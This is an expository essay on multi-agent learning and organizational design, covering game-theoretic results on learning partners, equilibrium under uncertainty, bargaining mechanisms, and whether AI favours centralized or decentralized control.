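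Dobrev's proof also covers a partner that learns. A learning rule is a fixed function from an agent's experience to its actions, so the model can include the rule and everything the partner has learned so far. The problem is again an ordinary one, but its solution can be quite different because agent 1's actions now affect how agent 2 will behave later.

For example, suppose both agents are at B and earning 7, and agent 2 always chooses its best response to agent 1's last action. If agent 1 switches to A and stays there, the team earns −30 once and 11 in every later round. The switch loses 37 in the first round and gains 4 in each later one, so it is worthwhile if at least ten more rounds follow. Suppose instead that agent 2 chooses its best response to how often agent 1 has played each action, and has seen B 100 times. It then plays B for 24 more rounds and C for another 249 before switching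 to A, and the team has a net gain only after about 930 rounds.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, conclude that an agent among other learners can't separate learning from teaching. In their example, one player earns a point more from "down" than from "up", whatever the other player does. But with a partner who notices the first player's choice and responds to it, the first player gets 2 from "down" and 3 from "up". An agent that treats its partner's behavior as fixed will choose "down" and get 2 instead of 3.

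Stone's paper, a reply to theirs, adds that teaching works only if the partner is learning, and that several teachers can interfere with each other. For example, two robots that meet in an aisle will go on blocking each other if one is trying to teach keeping left and the other is trying to teach keeping right. Stone also thinks single-agent methods can be useful as a first attempt even when their assumptions don't hold.

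### Partners that predict each other

The calculations about teaching assume that agent 1 knows how agent 2 learns. An agent that doesn't know this can list the rules its partner might follow, assign each a probability, and update these probabilities as it watches. This works well if the partner's actual rule is on the list. When both agents do this, though, each one's rule may be missing from the other's list.

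The economist John Nachbar gave an example with coins that also works with two robots that meet head-on every day. Each earns 1 if both keep to the same side, say both right, and loses 1 otherwise. Each believes that the other always keeps right, always keeps left or tosses a coin each day. A best response to this belief is to guess on the first day and then always keep to the side that the other robot chose first. But this rule isn't one of the three that the robots consider possible.

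Suppose robot 1 goes right and robot 2 goes left on the first day. On the second day, each copies the other's first move, so robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right. Each has now seen the other use both sides and concludes that the other chooses at random, with equal probability. If so, both sides are equally good, and neither robot has a reason to change its behavior. They can block each other every day from then on, while each remains convinced that it has an even chance of passing the next day.

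Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that this is a general problem. Suppose each player has a set of conventional strategies, such as all those that remember only the last ten rounds. The theorem requires the sets to be *neutral*, which roughly means that they don't favor one player or one action, and that they include trivial variants of every strategy in them. One would like both players to have beliefs that meet two conditions:

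- Whatever conventional strategies the two players use, each learns to predict how play will continue.
- Each player has a best response that is itself conventional.

In repeated games where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, no beliefs meet both conditions if the players care little enough about the future. In many games, this holds however much they care about it. Adding more complicated strategies to the sets doesn't help, because the best responses then become more complicated too. Nachbar notes that prediction can still succeed, but caution and good planning can't guarantee it.

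Teams may be better off than this suggests. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) points out that players need to predict only the strategies that a player acting optimally would use, rather than every conventional strategy. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

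### A grain of truth

An agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they assign nonzero probability to the strategies the other agents are actually using. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has such beliefs and chooses a best response to them, play approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

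It is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who believe the others' policies come from that set. Adding a missing best response may make it necessary to add another. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its list, agent 2's beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. If it does, agent 1 has to add that new policy to its own list, which may change agent 1's best response again.

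Leike and colleagues escaped this loop with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that reports whether a program's probability of outputting 1 exceeds a given threshold. The program may itself query the oracle, even about its own output. This seems to create a paradox, because a program could query which output it is more likely to give and then give the other one, making any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering that query at random. The program then gives each output half the time, so neither is more likely and the random answer is consistent with the program's behavior.

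With such an oracle, the set of all programs that can consult it also contains the best responses of agents who expect their environment to be one of those programs. Every agent can therefore treat the others as part of its subjective environment, even though they are equally capable and are treating it the same way. Each agent's environment is defined circularly, because it depends on the others' policies, which depend on their environments, which depend on the agent's own policy. But Leike and colleagues proved that this definition has a consistent solution, which is a Nash equilibrium.

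This assumes that the agents know the rules of the game. If they have to learn the rules, strong prior beliefs can keep them from trying anything new. Suppose one player wins when two coins match, and the other wins when they differ. The first keeps playing heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Each could do better by changing its play, but if each starts out nearly certain that any change would leave it with nothing forever, neither will find out. Leike and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling, which explores more, avoids this problem. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium even in games they don't know.

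A program can approximate such agents more and more closely, but it can never compute how close the approximation is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents a class of strategies that can be approximated in this way and that works for any game a computer can simulate.

An equilibrium may not be good enough for a team, though. In the climbing game, two agents that predict each other perfectly can keep getting a payoff of 7 forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players who always betray each other are also in equilibrium.

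### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in these results all leave themselves out of their models of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies *embedded* agents, which have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. An embedded agent predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

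This matters most for copies, such as two workers that run the same language model. Suppose both agents in the climbing game are playing B. Agent 1 assigns probability $q$ to its partner choosing the same letter as it does, and otherwise expects its partner to stay at B. Picking A then has an expected payoff of $11q - 30(1-q)$, and picking B has a payoff of 7, so A is better if $q$ is more than 37/41, or about 90%. An agent that treated its partner's choice as independent of its own would stay at B.

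Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behavior is linked to that of others. They also designed an ideal agent that starts out favoring simple universes. It expects others to resemble it to some extent, because a universe with similar agents can be described more briefly. Nobody could build this agent exactly, but Meulemans and colleagues see language models as a practical counterpart, which can predict both their own actions and what they will observe.

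Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. According to causal decision theory, agent 1 should ignore the link, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's. According to evidential decision theory, it should pick the action it would most like to learn it had chosen. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that this debate dates back to 1969 and that it matters in practice for software, which people copy all the time.

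Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss programs that can read each other's code. If each program predicts the other by running it, neither ever finishes. One solution is a program that cooperates immediately with 1% probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain ends after about 100 simulations on average, and both cooperate.

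Dobrev's reduction no longer works in the ordinary way when agent 2 reads agent 1's code. The reduction requires agent 2's policy to stay fixed while agent 1 looks for a best response, but here a change in agent 1's policy also changes agent 2's, even before agent 1 has acted. Agent 1's designer could still compare programs one by one and keep the best. However, this problem isn't a POMDP, because rewards in a POMDP depend on what an agent does, not on the rule it used to decide.

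A partner that only watches agent 1's actions can be treated as part of the environment, however sophisticated its nested beliefs are. Those beliefs come from what it has seen, so they can be included in the hidden state like any other memory.

### One agent's problem and the team's problem

Whether the reduction is useful also depends on what the designer controls. Shoham and colleagues identified five purposes in research on multi-agent learning, two of which concern design. One is to have a team of controllers run a dynamic system together. These agents must follow the algorithm they are given, so it rarely matters whether the result is an equilibrium. The other is to build one agent that does well among others, which the designer treats as part of its environment.

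Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, similarly distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, from that of a planner, who wants the whole group to do well. They think each needs some of the other's perspective. A planner has to understand what the individuals want and can do, and a capable individual can sometimes see which change would help everyone, including itself.

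I think the irreducibility claim is mostly wrong for someone adding one robot to an existing fleet. The designer can treat the other robots as part of the environment as long as they respond only to what the new robot does, not to its code or a shared design. The designer still needs a good model of them, including what they remember and how they learn, and the resulting problem may be too large to solve exactly.

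The claim is much stronger for someone designing the whole fleet. If the robots can't pool their information, the designer can't replace them with one controller, and planning for each robot separately may miss the best joint policy. In the climbing game, the best response to an agent that plays B is to play B, so a designer who starts with both agents playing B and improves one at a time will never reach the payoff of 11.

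## When agents have goals of their own

Every team so far has had one shared reward, so its members had no good reason to mislead each other. If two companies run robots on the same warehouse floor, each wants its own orders to go out first. When a dispatcher asks how urgent an order is, a company may exaggerate to get a faster robot.

Suppose company S holds the last loading slot of the day and company B wants to buy it. The slot is worth between $0 and $100 to each company, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own value. Each writes down a price. If B's price is at least as high as S's, B buys the slot at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise S keeps it.

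Neither company writes down its true value. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium of this game found by Chatterjee and Samuelson. S asks for two thirds of its value plus $25, and B offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33. If the slot is worth $30 to S and $90 to B, S asks for $45, B offers $68.33, and they trade at $56.67.

### The revelation principle

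A center could get the same result from honest reports. It asks each company for its true value, promises to work out the price that company would have written down, and applies the midpoint rule. If S's true value is $30 and it reports that, the center enters $45, as S would have done itself. If S reports $40 instead, the center enters $51.67. S could have written $51.67 in the original game but had no reason to, so it has no reason to report $40 now.

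The same argument works for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure. This is the *revelation principle*. Whatever outcome the agents reach by themselves, a center can reproduce it with a rule under which honest reporting is an equilibrium. On this view a center never has to do worse than a decentralized procedure, and it may do better. The principle makes three assumptions, though:

- **Free communication.** Each agent can report everything it knows at no cost. For the loading slot that is one number, but for a robot it could be everything it has seen during a shift.
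- **Unlimited computation.** The center can work out what every agent would have done in the original procedure.
- **Commitment.** The center sticks to its rule after it has heard the reports.

The center must commit to following its rule, even when breaking it would increase the total gain. With the prices above, the companies trade only if the slot is worth at least $25 more to B than to S. If they honestly report $50 for S and $60 for B, the rule leaves the slot with S. But the center now knows that a sale would gain $10, and if it cares about the total gain, it will want to break the rule and arrange one. Companies that expect this will stop reporting honestly.

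### What even a committed center can't do

Ideally, the slot would go to whichever company values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee this if honest reporting must be an equilibrium, neither company may expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. The theorem applies whenever the companies' ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range can occur.

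The center could remove the incentive to lie by charging B the value that S reports and paying S the value that B reports. Each company's report would then affect whether the sale happens, but not its own price. But if S reports $30 and B reports $90, B pays $30 and S receives $90, so somebody has to supply the other $60. This subsidy averages $16.67 per slot, and by the theorem no smaller one would be enough. It equals the entire average gain from perfect trading.

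Without a subsidy, the midpoint game is the best available procedure for this example. B values the slot more in half of all cases, but the companies trade in only 28%. Since they miss only the trades that would gain less than $25, they get 84% of the possible gains. A fixed price of $50 that either side can refuse gets 75%. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains.

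The theorem does not cover every set of possible values. If S's value can only be 1 or 4 and B's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money it has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find cases in which efficient trade is possible.

The right to refuse matters most for the choice between central and decentralized control. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found honest, efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some participants may expect to lose by them. A broker between two companies can't impose such a procedure, but a controller with authority over both fleets can. This benefit of authority is separate from any gain in the speed of collecting information.

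### Two managers and a headquarters

In many organizations the center has authority but can't commit to a rule. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies a firm that can settle in advance only who makes which decision. Its managers communicate by *cheap talk*, meaning that their messages don't directly affect payoffs and can't be verified.

Suppose a firm has a northern and a southern warehouse, and each sends out one truck a day. Each manager knows which departure time would suit the local customers. The firm also saves money if the trucks leave close together, because they can exchange goods on the road. The warehouses' profits are

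$$\pi_1 = K_1 - (d_1-\theta_1)^2 - \delta(d_1-d_2)^2$$

$$\pi_2 = K_2 - (d_2-\theta_2)^2 - \delta(d_1-d_2)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the departure time, $\theta_i$ is the locally ideal time, $K_i$ is the highest possible profit and $\delta$ is the importance of coordination compared with local fit. The ideal times are independent of each other, and here each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m.

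Manager 1 maximizes $\lambda\pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2$, and manager 2 does the same with the weights reversed. The bias $\lambda$ runs from 1/2, for managers who care equally about both warehouses, to 1, for managers who care only about their own. Headquarters maximizes $\pi_1+\pi_2$. Under centralization, both managers report to headquarters, which chooses both times. Under decentralization, the managers simultaneously send each other one message, and then each chooses a time.

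Managers have a reason to exaggerate under both centralization and decentralization. Under centralization with $\delta = 1$, headquarters gives 60% weight to a warehouse's own ideal time and 40% to the other's. If the northern manager's ideal time is 2:00 and the southern manager's is noon on average, an honest report from the northern manager means the northern truck leaves at about 1:12, earlier than that manager wants. Reporting a later time makes the truck leave later. Under decentralization, the northern manager also wants the southern truck to leave later, closer to the northern one. The southern manager cares more about southern customers and adjusts too little, so the northern manager again benefits from exaggerating.

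A manager whose ideal time is $\theta$ hours after noon would like the listener to believe $(1+b)\theta$, where $b$ is

$$b_C = \frac{(2\lambda-1)\,\delta}{\lambda+\delta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad b_D = \frac{(2\lambda-1)(\lambda+\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda)+\delta}$$

under centralization and decentralization respectively. As coordination becomes more important, $b_C$ rises and $b_D$ falls. Headquarters pays less attention to local conditions when it cares more about keeping the trucks together, so the managers have to shout louder to be heard. A fellow manager, by contrast, becomes more willing to adjust when a mismatch is expensive, so there is less need to exaggerate.

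The table shows the losses when managers weight their own profits three times as heavily as the other warehouse's ($\lambda = 0.75$). The losses are scaled so that the variances of the two ideal times add up to 1.

| Importance of coordination, $\delta$ | Ideal time is 2:00, wants headquarters to believe | Wants the other manager to believe | Loss, centralized | Loss, decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
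| 0.1 | 2:07 | 4:57 | 0.158 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 2:34 | 3:28 | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 2:56 | 3:03 | 0.537 | 0.539 |

The listeners know about the exaggeration, so they can't trust an exact time. Only rough messages are credible, and they get rougher farther from noon, where the temptation to exaggerate is stronger. With $\delta = 1$, headquarters can learn at best that the northern manager's ideal time is between 1:48 and 5:00, while the southern manager can learn only that it is between 1:03 and 5:00. Managers with any bias always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both warehouses. The difference disappears as coordination becomes all-important.

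### When decentralization wins

Headquarters makes unbiased decisions with poor information about both warehouses. Each manager makes a biased decision but knows the local ideal time exactly. Alonso and colleagues worked out which of these problems is worse:

- If $\lambda$ is between 1/2 and 17/28, decentralization wins however important coordination is. At 17/28, a manager's own profits count about one and a half times as much as the other warehouse's.
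- If $\delta$ is above zero but below about 0.193, decentralization wins however biased the managers are.
- Otherwise, centralization wins if the bias is above a threshold, which falls from 1 toward 17/28 as coordination becomes more important. With $\lambda = 0.75$, centralization takes over at a $\delta$ of about 0.39.

The two arrangements do equally well if the managers are unbiased or the trucks don't need to coordinate, and their results converge as $\delta$ grows without limit.

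The first condition is the surprising one, because it contradicts the common view that coordination requires centralization. But the advantage of decentralization is very small. By the paper's formulas, it reduces the losses of managers with $\lambda = 0.6$ by 0.4% when $\delta$ is 1, and by less than 0.02% when $\delta$ is 10. The result is a good reason not to centralize just because coordination matters a lot, but a gain this small hardly justifies dismantling a headquarters that already works.

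Coordination gets harder when one manager chooses first and the other can see the choice. The first manager sticks closer to the local ideal time, knowing that the other will have to adjust, and the second exaggerates more in the hope of influencing the first. When managers decide in this order and their local conditions are equally uncertain, centralization is better for any bias once coordination is important enough, though for any given $\delta$ decentralization is still better if the bias is small enough.

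The model also suggests that a decentralized firm should pay each manager partly for the other divisions' success. General Motors is the paper's main example. Before 1918, its division managers received a share of their own division's profits, whatever the company earned. GM later set up committees where the divisions exchanged information, and it introduced a bonus plan that also counted company profits. Its president, Alfred Sloan, thought the bonus plan did almost as much as the coordination system to make decentralization work. This fits the theory, but Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tested its predictions.

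### Unequal divisions

Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, independently developed a very similar model in which the divisions can differ. Division $i$ loses

$$k_i\left[(1-r_i)(d_i-\theta_i)^2 + r_i(d_i-d_j)^2\right]$$

where $k_i$ reflects its size and $r_i$ is how much it depends on coordination. In the main analysis each manager cares only about one division. If the divisions are alike, the usual advice holds, with decentralization for a low need for coordination and centralization for a high one.

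When one division depends less on coordination than the other, the outcome is closer to what that division prefers. Suppose $r$ is 0.2 for the northern warehouse and 0.8 for the southern one, they are the same size, and their ideal times are 2:00 and noon. Even if both managers know all this, the northern truck leaves at 1:54 and the southern one at 1:31. The total loss would be smallest if they left at 1:39 and 1:23. The southern manager gives in because the southern warehouse loses so much from a mismatch, and the northern manager can take advantage of that.

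Rantakari therefore adds two structures. In *partial centralization*, headquarters runs one division and leaves the other to its manager. In *directional authority*, one manager runs both. Either can beat both full centralization and full decentralization if the divisions differ enough. When one division depends more on coordination but local fit matters about equally to both, its own manager should run it and headquarters should run the other. When local fit also matters less to the dependent division, the other division's manager should keep running their own division, and either they or headquarters should run the dependent one.

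If one manager is to run both divisions, it should be the one who cares less about coordination, other things equal. Either manager would coordinate the two decisions, but the choice of manager affects which division's local conditions the decisions fit. The better choice is the manager of the division where a poor fit does more harm.

Both models assume that managers already know their local conditions and can't prove what they say. Liu and Migrow (2022), in *When does centralization undermine adaptation?*, let managers gather information and disclose it in a form others can verify. They find that in this setting centralization may always outperform decentralization if the managers know how much weight headquarters gives each division.

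### Hayek and the man on the spot

The best-known argument for decentralized decisions is that a central planner lacks local knowledge, which would be a problem even if every agent were honest. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, considered whether one authority could plan a whole economy. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central board would receive statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, although those differences may determine what somebody should do. Because conditions also keep changing, Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

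That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided that information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The 2-minute penalty on job J1 in the assignment problem worked in much the same way, except that in a market the traders find the right price themselves.

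Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process far more of that data. Walmart's head office, for example, can now learn from sales data the kind of thing that only a local shopkeeper used to know. Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a central computer system in the 1980s to instruct stores when to mix dough, when to bake and whether to call in extra staff.

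Their model is about who should own a firm's assets. If a manager's knowledge can't be transferred, the manager should also own the assets that go with it, such as a café and its ovens, because ownership makes it more worthwhile to learn what the neighborhood likes. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own both. For $N$ similar managers, central ownership is then sure to be better if

$$c > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,a\right)$$

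Here $c$ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, $K$ is the number of local businesses headquarters can keep track of, and $a$ is the share of the uncoordinated value a manager could achieve without headquarters. With 20 cafés and $a = 0.1$, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 2.2 if headquarters can follow only ten of them, but by just 1.1 if it can follow all 20. (Central ownership may also be better below these figures, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

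The evidence that this is already happening is mixed. In cases like Mrs. Fields, headquarters took decisions away from store managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that the four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But market share measures a firm's size, and a large firm can still leave many decisions to its branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons why some decisions may stay local: AI may handle rare situations badly, signals take time to travel, and laws or preferences may keep a human in charge.

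Goldfarb objects in a reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that headquarters has know-how of its own. In a restaurant chain, head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow the franchise manual. AI could give an independent restaurant the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a chain could afford before, so the owner might not need a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow this way, but expect centralization to win where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. I don't think either side can settle this by argument alone, because the outcome depends on whose knowledge AI captures first and who gets to use it.

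### Knowledge that can't travel and knowledge that agents withhold

A central planner can be poorly informed because agents can't put what they know into a report, or because they choose to misreport it. Hayek's shipper is an example of the first problem, as is a forklift driver who may feel that a load is about to shift but can't convey that in a report. The northern warehouse manager is an example of the second, since the manager could easily report an ideal time of 2:00 but chooses to exaggerate.

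These problems need different solutions. Better sensors, or a model trained on what experienced drivers do, may capture some of what the driver knows. Faster links and more computing power won't make the manager honest. The headquarters in Alonso and colleagues' model has effortless communication and unlimited computation, but it still receives only rough messages. In discussing Hayek's argument, Alonso and colleagues note that local knowledge can favor decentralization even when communication is effortless. To get better reports, the firm has to reduce the managers' bias, commit to a rule or make the reports verifiable.

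The firm could also stop relying on reports. If headquarters read the ideal departure time directly from customers' orders, the northern manager's exaggeration would no longer matter. In the model, a fully informed headquarters achieves the best possible result, which biased managers can't match even when they know everything. AI that extracts local conditions from raw records therefore helps headquarters with both problems, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is most convincing in such cases. The argument is weaker if the managers keep the records themselves, because they can then enter a late departure time as easily as report one.
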